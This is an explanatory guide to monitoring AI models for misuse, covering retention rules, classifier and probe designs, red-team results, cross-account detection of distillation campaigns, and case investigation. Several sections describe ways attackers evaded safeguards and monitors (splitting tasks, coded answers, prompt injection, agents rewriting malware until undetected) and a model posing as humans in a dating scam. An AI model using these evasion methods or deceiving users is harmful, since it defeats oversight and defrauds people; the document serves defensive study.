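
### Where things stood in December 2026

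*Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November and that companies using the system must keep prompts and answers on their own servers for 30 days. By 25 November the system was in public beta on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. Only eligible organisations can use it.

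Other business customers remain under the June rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to every version of Fable and Mythos up to 5.2, released on 9 November. Eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention in their own internal applications until they move to the new system. Anthropic can withdraw this permission, including in response to misuse.

The position on Bedrock is less clear. A later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, that its staff may review flagged traffic, and that it does not share the stored text with developers. The main guide said nearly the opposite in June, when AWS passed the data to Anthropic.

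The later version appears in the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service for customers with strict rules about where their data may go. That documentation notes that services may vary by region, so the later version may not apply to a customer in Ohio. However, Anthropic's help page and Pogorelec's report both describe Bedrock data as staying with AWS and make no exception for other regions, so AWS has probably changed the arrangement more widely. A company that depends on this arrangement can query Bedrock for the modes a model accepts, and should get the terms in writing. The European page also says that zero data retention for eligible customers ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their Fable traffic for up to 30 days too.

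### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI, too, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. According to OpenAI's data documentation, approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs, but are then responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

Zero data retention has exceptions even for these customers. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. Some OpenAI services, such as the one that stores conversations for later use, are not eligible because they can't operate without keeping data. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can also tell a particular customer in writing that they can no longer use a model without retention. Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may store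 flagged content and have people read it.

Customers with zero data retention may also face more interruptions. In cybersecurity, OpenAI applies its usual account limits to them and also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing to look for patterns across requests and previewed it on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. As in Anthropic's design, customers can hold the stored conversations, and automated software scans them. But according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company also receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against an account.

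An ignored alert is therefore less of a problem in OpenAI's design, because the developer can step in. The drawback is that OpenAI may restrict a customer without having read the conversation, and to prove its innocence, the customer may have to share the material it was trying to protect.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Whether the provider's staff can read them | Who learns of a suspicious pattern |
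| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's June rule, for direct customers | Anthropic | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, in AWS's European documentation | AWS | AWS staff may read flagged traffic | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | No | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No, unless the customer shares them | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity |
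| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes, for flagged content | OpenAI |

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes many prompts, nearly all account records and, usually, network addresses. Hashed user IDs remain personal data for an operator that can link them back to its customers.

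The regulation doesn't set a number of days for keeping data. It requires an organisation to collect only the data it needs for its purpose and to delete that data once it is no longer needed. A deployer that keeps prompts for 30 days should therefore be able to explain why seven would not be enough. It can't just rely on Anthropic's reasoning, because, as Help Net Security observes, Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that the period has to be 30 days.

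An organisation also needs a legal basis for storing personal data. For misuse monitoring this will often be its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people whose data it stores. The GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests, so it is reasonable to argue that misuse monitoring is one too. But legitimate interests alone are not enough for information about health, religion, politics or sex life. People tell chatbots such things uninvited, so an operator that saves every prompt will store them even if it doesn't want to. This is a strong reason to scan prompts first and keep only those the scan flags, although the operator then cannot connect requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

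A company that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible for the suppliers that process it, and a supplier can't bring in another firm without the company's authorisation. InfoQ's list of consequences for Bedrock customers therefore included amended contracts, an updated list of suppliers and a review of the legal basis for each use of Fable 5. A company must also tell people that it stores their prompts, and they can ask for a copy.

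### How long to keep what

Stored conversations are a target for thieves, and prompts may contain source code, medical histories or merger plans. If someone steals them, the GDPR generally requires the organisation responsible to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow customers to hold the conversations themselves. This avoids one large collection at the developer but creates many smaller ones, and some customers will protect theirs less well than Anthropic would have.

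Courts can also demand access to stored data. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because the company had never held their data. Farris raised a similar concern about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. The DeepLearning.AI article adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a lawsuit against them could give a court access to logs on a customer's servers.

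Deleting everything quickly can also destroy evidence. Sourcegraph's leaked token, for example, had been public for more than six weeks when the intruder took over the console. With only 30 days of logs, an investigator that day could not have checked whether anyone had used the token in the first two weeks after the leak. An attacker who knows the retention period can spread out the steps of an attack so that records of the early ones are deleted before the later ones take place. Anthropic has not disclosed how much traffic its software compares at once, so customers can't judge how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

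Operators can reduce this conflict by keeping different kinds of records for different periods. The Sourcegraph investigator would mainly have needed to know when and from where someone used the token, which reveals much less about people than their conversations do. An operator might reasonably keep full text for 30 days, login times, request counts and hashed IDs for a year, and conversations in an open case until it closes. The right periods depend on the product. A mental-health chatbot has good reason to delete text sooner than a coding tool, because its users are more likely to disclose private matters and less likely to attack a network.

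## Detecting misuse in single requests and across accounts

A deployer that keeps good records still has to find the few that point to misuse among millions of ordinary ones. Software can check each request as it arrives, which works when a single exchange reveals the misuse, such as a plain request for a nerve agent recipe. Detecting misuse spread across many conversations or accounts requires other methods, which are less mature.

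### Screening one request at a time

The simplest check is a keyword rule, which flags any text that contains a listed word or phrase. It takes very little computation to run, but it doesn't account for meaning. A rule for the word "breach" would flag a student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's detectors with this kind of harmless question. The same rule would miss a hacker who never uses the word. Keyword rules work best for text with few innocent uses, such as the web address of a known phishing site.

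A classifier scores the text as a whole. Developers build one by training a model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Anthropic has a language model write these examples from a list of harmful and harmless topics, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that training on the harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learned the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests more precisely. In preliminary tests, retraining on the kinds of harmless request that an earlier version had blocked also reduced false positives. Application operators can do the same with requests that their reviewers clear.

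That first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

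They compared the two designs by paying people to attack them with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a vulnerability as serious if a single method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts and two in the newer one in 226,000, about half the rate. The newer design cost 50% more to run.

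### Checks on the model's internal signals

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A simple probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

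Only the organisation that runs a model can access its activations. A hospital that hosts an open-weight model can therefore add a probe that reads them, but a travel agency that rents a model through a cloud platform can't.

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google both trained and serves, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averaged its score over the whole prompt. When they placed an attack request inside a prompt of harmless code, often close to a million tokens long, this probe missed 99% of the attacks because the few suspicious lines barely affected the average. Better designs score the prompt by its highest-scoring short stretch of text. The next table compares the design they selected with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge each prompt.

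| Test prompts | Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short coding requests | False positive | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless coding prompts | False positive | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False positive | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False positive | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
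| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed attack | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed attack | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed attack | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Missed attack | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both methods rarely flagged ordinary coding, but they often confused attackers with network defenders. The researchers assembled the test sets themselves, partly from synthetic conversations, so the rates in Google's live traffic may be quite different. The rates also depend on the probe's threshold, which the researchers set by counting one false positive on ordinary traffic as heavily as ten missed attacks. A deployer more worried about attacks could lower the threshold and accept more false positives. Google has since deployed probes that draw on this work in production.

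### A cheap check first, a costlier one second

Checking every request with a capable model could nearly double the cost of a service, so large deployers run a cheap check on every request and a better one on those that look suspicious. In one of Google's experiments, a probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system starts with a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation relates to a topic such as biology. A more expensive check runs only if it does.

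In Anthropic's latest published design, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
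| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (older design) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It is the share of all requests that the system would refuse, so it includes real misuse and is not strictly a false positive rate. The paper compares it with 0.38% for the first version. But the older design in the paper's own comparison table refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains little of that fall. The cost saving is much clearer. The first version added 23% to computing costs, and the newest adds less than 1%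 if the older design in the table costs about the same as the first version.

Nobody can measure a detection rate on live traffic without already knowing which requests are malicious, so the evidence on missed attacks comes from paid attackers. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Because the rate in the table is based on a single discovery, a second would have doubled it to about 0.010, which is worse than the rates for two of the cheaper design's predecessors. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also completely broke the two-classifier system, though this took much effort and automated tools.

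Operators that can't train a classifier can download a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which labels text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that these models are often tied to the categories their makers chose, so operators should test a guard model on their own kind of traffic before using it.

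### Why rare misuse produces so many false positives

Suppose a general-purpose chat service receives 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier that uses little compute catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A model that uses more compute then checks the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff need 20 minutes to review each remaining request.

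| Point in the process | Malicious requests | Harmless requests | Time to review them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 10 | 9,999,990 | Not feasible |
| After the cheap classifier | 9.5 | About 10,000 | About 3,340 hours |
| After the costlier model | About 9 | About 100 | About 36 hours |

The service needs 36 hours of review for each day of traffic, or six to seven full-time staff over a seven-day week. Eleven of every twelve cases these staff open will be innocent, even though both checks would get excellent results in laboratory tests.

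Catching more malicious requests doesn't reduce this workload. If the low-compute classifier caught 99% instead of 95%, the service would find one more malicious request every two or three days. Halving its false positives would save staff almost 17 hours every day. A deployer may prefer the saved hours for fraud, but for biological weapons, catching one more request may be worth far more than the reviewers' time.

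The share of correct flags also depends on how common misuse is. With 1,000 malicious requests a day instead of 10, the same two checks would send reviewers about 900 malicious requests and 100 harmless ones, so nine in ten flags would be correct. A deployer usually doesn't know how many requests are malicious, so it can't predict what share of its flags will be correct from a classifier's published error rates alone.

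The example assumes that the more expensive model can clear 99% of the false flags. This is optimistic if both checks learned from the same examples and make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Combining different kinds of check is therefore likely to work better than running two similar ones.

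Published error rates fall on both sides of the assumed 0.1%. For a service handling 10 million requests a day, the 0.7% that Google's selected probe reached on ordinary coding requests would produce 70,000 false flags, and Anthropic's 0.05% would produce 5,000 refusals. Anthropic can tolerate that many because the software refuses without anyone reading the request, and most people can rephrase. A deployer can therefore use one threshold for blocking an answer and a stricter one for opening a case against a customer.

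Appeals give a partial view of how often enforcement goes wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals but 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.4%, since many people whose accounts are wrongly closed will never appeal. Some bans were also for reasons other than misuse, such as use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

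### How a narrow purpose changes the sum

The travel agency's assistant might receive 20,000 requests a day. If misuse is as rare there as in the general service, a malicious request arrives about once every 50 days. The first classifier alone would produce 20 false flags a day, which would take nearly seven hours to review. Unlike a general service, though, the agency can flag only requests that are both suspicious and unrelated to travel. If this removes nine flags in ten, staff can review the remaining two in 40 minutes, without a second model. The assistant can also decline all off-topic requests, so that staff need to look only at customers who keep trying.

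This condition does not help against a fraudster who books flights with stolen cards, because their requests are all about travel and the fraud shows up only in the booking and payment records.

A narrow purpose helps detection most when misuse looks different from the product's normal use. For a company that sells a security-testing tool, it makes false flags more common, because legitimate customers ask how to attack networks. Suppose they send 20,000 such requests a day. If the company's detector wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, as Google's probe did with harmless security questions, it would produce about 1,340 false flags a day, which would take almost 450 hours to review. The company would do better to check something other than the wording, such as whether the server being tested belongs to a client who has authorised the work.

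### Misuse that no single request reveals

A person can divide a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless, then combine the results. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this with questions that strong models refused to answer and that were too hard for a weak model without safeguards. Splitting up the questions helped attackers more than earlier methods did, and detectors that judged one prompt at a time failed to detect it. Detectors that kept a history of prompts showed promise.

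A user can also spread the steps over separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) found that this works across several subjects and model families, because safeguards that assess each conversation separately never cover the whole goal. It proposes tracking what a user has obtained so far, whatever the user's apparent intent. A deployer would then check, for example, whether the last thirty answers a user received add up to a working attack tool, even if each answer was acceptable.

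When someone uses stolen credentials, the account's activity differs from the real customer's habits, as in the earlier example of the coding company's key. A single limit for all customers works badly here, because 60,000 requests a day may be routine for one company and very unusual for another. A deployer has to compare each account with its own past activity, which isn't possible for a new account.

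Illicit distillation can also look like ordinary business use. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a simulation in which an account collecting answers to train a rival model makes about 33 requests per session and a heavy legitimate user makes about 25, so volume hardly separates them. The simulated distiller sends requests steadily, about three seconds apart, and builds its prompts from a template. The legitimate user pauses for about twelve seconds on average, much less regularly, and varies the wording. These numbers are assumptions of the simulation, so they are guesses about where to look and not evidence that the method works. A company that processes invoices in an overnight batch would also send regular requests from a template.

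### Scoring a whole sequence

To catch a harmful task that someone has split into steps, a monitor can score the conversation so far instead of only the latest message. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. The monitor caught 78% of the split-up harmful tasks when it scored only the agent's current message, and 96% when it scored the full history. In both cases, the monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a hundred times the false positive rate in the example above. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get up to 100,000 false flags.

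Timing also matters, because a deployer can't recall stolen data once an agent has sent it. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords, logs in and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues count a flag in this transcript as well timed if it comes between message 25 and message 68. The monitor with the full history produced a well-timed flag in only 17% of harmful transcripts, mostly because it flagged too early, often at preparatory steps. Their best monitor reached 50%.

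A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on what it scores. The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A full-history monitor that judged the intent of the tasks did no better than chance. When asked to judge the agent's actions instead, it separated harmful from harmless transcripts almost perfectly and still caught 94% of the split-up tasks.

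Even these monitors, when run on most of the models tested, flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. These are false positives for someone who wants to stop an agent, because no harm happened, but a series of refused requests may still be useful evidence when investigating a customer. The test also has important limits, because one Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all their tools, and real attackers adapt.

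Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 14. A monitor with the complete logs caught five of the 12 that the first had missed, but it missed six that the first had caught, because the important lines were buried among ordinary ones. A monitor given only a limited selection of messages caught 19. With so few attacks, the exact proportions mean little, but deployers have good reason to test what they put into a long-term history before paying to process all of it.

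### Grouping conversations by automated summary

All of these methods need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's Clio is a system for discovering what people do with Claude, including misuse nobody has anticipated. *Clio* (2024) describes how the system works, as does *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from it.

1. A language model describes each conversation by its main features, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
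2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups.
3. A language model writes a title and summary for each group. The system removes groups that contain few users or few conversations, for example under 50.
4. A further model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.
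5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to "writing a dark comedy".

An analyst might find 300 accounts writing affectionate messages to strangers and steering them towards the same payment app. Each message would pass a classifier, but together the accounts look like a romance scam. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), Clio can help Anthropic detect new threat actors, and the company used it to monitor questions about elections in 2024.

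Removing small groups protects privacy but also hides a careful person who works alone. The ten malicious requests in the earlier example would disappear at the third step, so Clio is better at revealing mass abuse than at finding one would-be poisoner.

Anthropic has also experimented with summarising the activity of agents that operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, presents early research on a system that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can judge a large amount of activity at once.

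Analysts can also start by selecting which users to examine. For its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it regards as adversarial. It found roughly 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Selecting by user narrowed the search, but Anthropic still had to separate the worrying projects from the rest.

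### Linking accounts: the distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

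This comes to an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone. The prompts were unremarkable too. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it compared accounts and found that hundreds of them had sent variations of the same prompt, tens of thousands of times in total, all aimed at one narrow skill.

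Anthropic linked the accounts through traces they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns, as if a program were distributing the work among them. Investigators used technical details attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect, but the details attached to its requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Some other companies had noticed the same actors on their own platforms, which supported the attributions.

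Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A coordinated switch like this is a sign that accounts are linked, because unrelated customers seldom change models at the same time.

Anthropic ran the service under attack and could inspect the traffic, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls that it already supported. The number of campaigns it missed is unknown.

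*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods only partly overlap, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from new traffic and how much from better detection. Alibaba's software had inserted the same instruction into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and repeated text like this helps investigators connect accounts.

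Sometimes the fraudulent accounts relay requests from real users. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, so no limit on individual accounts would have caught it.

Shared traces can also be misleading, because two accounts with the same payment card and network may belong to the same reseller without serving the same threat actor. Distillers often buy access from resellers that manage many fraudulent accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. One group of accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

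### What remains when accounts share no obvious trace

A careful operator can avoid reusing cards and networks, but the deployer can still see the questions and when they arrive. An independent researcher has tested how useful each of these two signals is for detecting misuse.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that summarises the topics of each account's questions and compares that summary with the previous month's traffic. The method looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal in the same direction, and raises an alarm only if the group stands out more than innocent groups did in past weeks. Innocent groups are common because hundreds of students with the same homework ask about the same subject at the same time.

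Khilar added 50 simulated distillation accounts to a public log of real conversations. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the method caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. For campaigns that mixed in ordinary questions, a refined version succeeded in 50% to 96% of weeks.

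The test conditions were generous, because the simulated accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those examined. When their share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that both worked and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 distillers would make up 0.05%. The method also doesn't show why accounts behave alike. When Khilar simulated an honest customer running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the method raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. When it did detect a campaign, nearly all the accounts it flagged were part of that campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

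Timing can help a deployer find the other accounts in a campaign. In a hypothetical campaign, eight copies of a program take turns using forty accounts. Each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request, so no more than eight accounts are busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon starts. Forty unrelated customers would sometimes all be busy together and sometimes all be quiet. The deployer can detect the campaign's more regular pattern from the start and end times of requests, without reading them.

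Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and used timing to rank all the others by how likely they were to belong to it. With 20 minutes of traffic, this method ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time for several common types of campaign software. Some of these tests used a real service's traffic, with up to about 3,000 accounts. Searching such traffic without any known campaign accounts mostly failed.

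A company that spreads its work over several of its own accounts produces the same regularity, so timing alone is a poor reason to ban an account. Timing is more useful after an investigator has confirmed a few accounts by other means. Khilar also quotes one provider's report that its own classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours and have a false positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate just below that limit, the classifiers would still wrongly flag close to 1,000 of every million honest accounts.

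### What no single deployer can see

An operation can divide its work among different companies' models so that no company sees enough to recognise the misuse. Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone they met there was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, who made the live video calls that Claude couldn't. A third model produced the profile pictures.

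Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. The company whose model made the pictures had even less evidence, since a portrait of a smiling person does not indicate fraud. Most of the accounts came from reseller networks that Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch, so in this case it was easier to recognise how the studio obtained access than how it used Claude.

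The same limit applies to accounts. Distillers use resellers that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so one campaign may look like several small ones. A threat actor can also do the sensitive part of a job on an open-weight model they run themselves and send only harmless-looking questions to a commercial service.

Distillers can also get training data without sending requests themselves. According to Anthropic, some resellers save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them to laboratories as training data, often without the customers' knowledge. A deployer might identify the reseller, but the requests come from real people who want the answers, so nothing in them would show that someone later sold the replies.

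## Investigating an alert

An alert is only a reason to investigate. In the earlier example of a general-purpose chat service, eleven of every twelve cases that reached human reviewers were innocent, so most investigations should end quickly with nothing found. In the rest, investigators need enough evidence to justify closing an account or warning someone.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles misuse of its own models. Its team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, attributes it to someone only where the evidence allows, disrupts it and uses the findings to strengthen safeguards. The team can therefore complete a case without identifying who was responsible.

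### From a flag to a documented case

Suppose the company that sells the coding tool gets an alert that a customer has asked the assistant for a program that copies saved passwords out of a web browser. Thieves want such programs, but so do penetration testers, and makers of password managers write them so that new customers can import their old passwords.

An employee starts by reading the whole session and the tool log. The customer later asked for a version that sends the passwords to an outside server and gets past antivirus software, and the assistant wrote it. A password manager needs neither feature. The employee also checks whether the customer's login or key has been stolen, because a thief's activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the attacks blended in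 with the owners' normal traffic. Here the account is four days old and every login came from the same computer, so theft is unlikely.

Next, the employee searches for other accounts with the same payment card, computer or prompts, and finds two. One has been writing fake parcel-delivery emails, and the other has built a website for a holiday cottage. A link between accounts doesn't show that someone misused all of them. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing software for armed drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Investigators may also find links outside the deployer's own records. In another case, Anthropic's investigators connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account because the sites shared a hosting setup.

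After saving the logs, the employee asks the customer what the program is for. The customer claims to be testing a client's security and sends a letter of permission. The employee calls the client using the number on the client's website, not the one in the letter, and learns that the client never ordered a test. Even a real record of security work would not have proved that the customer's work was legitimate. A hacker whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, after breaking into both and extorting them.

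The employee then estimates uplift, the extra ability the model gave the customer. Anthropic assesses this by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Free programs for stealing browser passwords already exist, so the assistant mainly saved the customer time there. It may have helped more with evading antivirus software.

The number of messages is a poor guide to uplift. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical because its safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models. Another user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

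Attribution involves several separate claims, and the evidence may be strong for one and weak for another. The shared card and computer make it very likely that one person runs the three accounts, but they don't show who that person is or whether anyone else is involved. In a Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for government clients and not part of the state. According to Anthropic, investigators can no longer treat technical skill as a clue to state backing, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a team.

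The employee's record of the case keeps what the logs show apart from what the employee concludes.

| Part of the record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Classifier flag, 3 March, 22:14 UTC |
| What the logs show | The assistant wrote a program that copies browser passwords, sends them to an outside server and avoids antivirus software; a linked account wrote fake delivery emails |
| What the employee infers | The customer planned to email the program to victims |
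| Lawful explanation | The customer claimed to be running a security test; the named client denied ordering one |
| Help from the model | Saved time on copying passwords; probably more help with avoiding antivirus software |
| Who is responsible | High confidence that one person runs all three accounts; identity unknown |
| Still unknown | Whether anyone received the program |
| Evidence saved | Conversations, tool logs, logins and payment details for the three accounts, with the names of staff who read them |

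### Describing an attack with MITRE ATT&CK

Investigators of hacking cases often add a description of the attack in a standard vocabulary. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the steps that attackers take. It groups them by tactic, meaning what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that aim and gives each one a number. Companies can use these numbers to compare cases without exchanging their customers' conversations.

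To map a case, an investigator writes down each action in plain words, finds the closest entry and notes the evidence for it. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic in order to plant malware on their devices. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. An investigator could map part of this activity as follows.

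| What the group did | Tactic | Technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered web addresses for phishing | Resource development | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (T1583.001) |
| Sent phishing emails | Initial access | Phishing (T1566) |
| Stole passwords saved in browsers | Credential access | Credentials from Web Browsers (T1555.003) |
| Added its own devices to victims' accounts | Persistence | Device Registration (T1098.005) |
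| Altered malware until security products stopped flagging it | Defence evasion | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) |
| Exported whole mailboxes | Collection | Email Collection (T1114) |

Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the group. It disrupted the activity, as in all its cyber cases, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, which is more cautious than naming the group outright. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, which gives the account some outside support.

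The table omits the newest part of the operation. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote and retested any detected malware until it passed. ATT&CK has an entry for disguising a file, but none for an agent that does so repeatedly without human involvement.

### What a study of 832 banned accounts can and can't tell us

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published exercise of this kind. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of the accounts and investigators others. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

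They found that 560 accounts, or 67%, had used Claude for malware development. This broad category covers writing attack scripts, but also code that hides a browser's identity from websites or manages accounts automatically. The figure does not show that the malware worked or that anyone used it on a victim.

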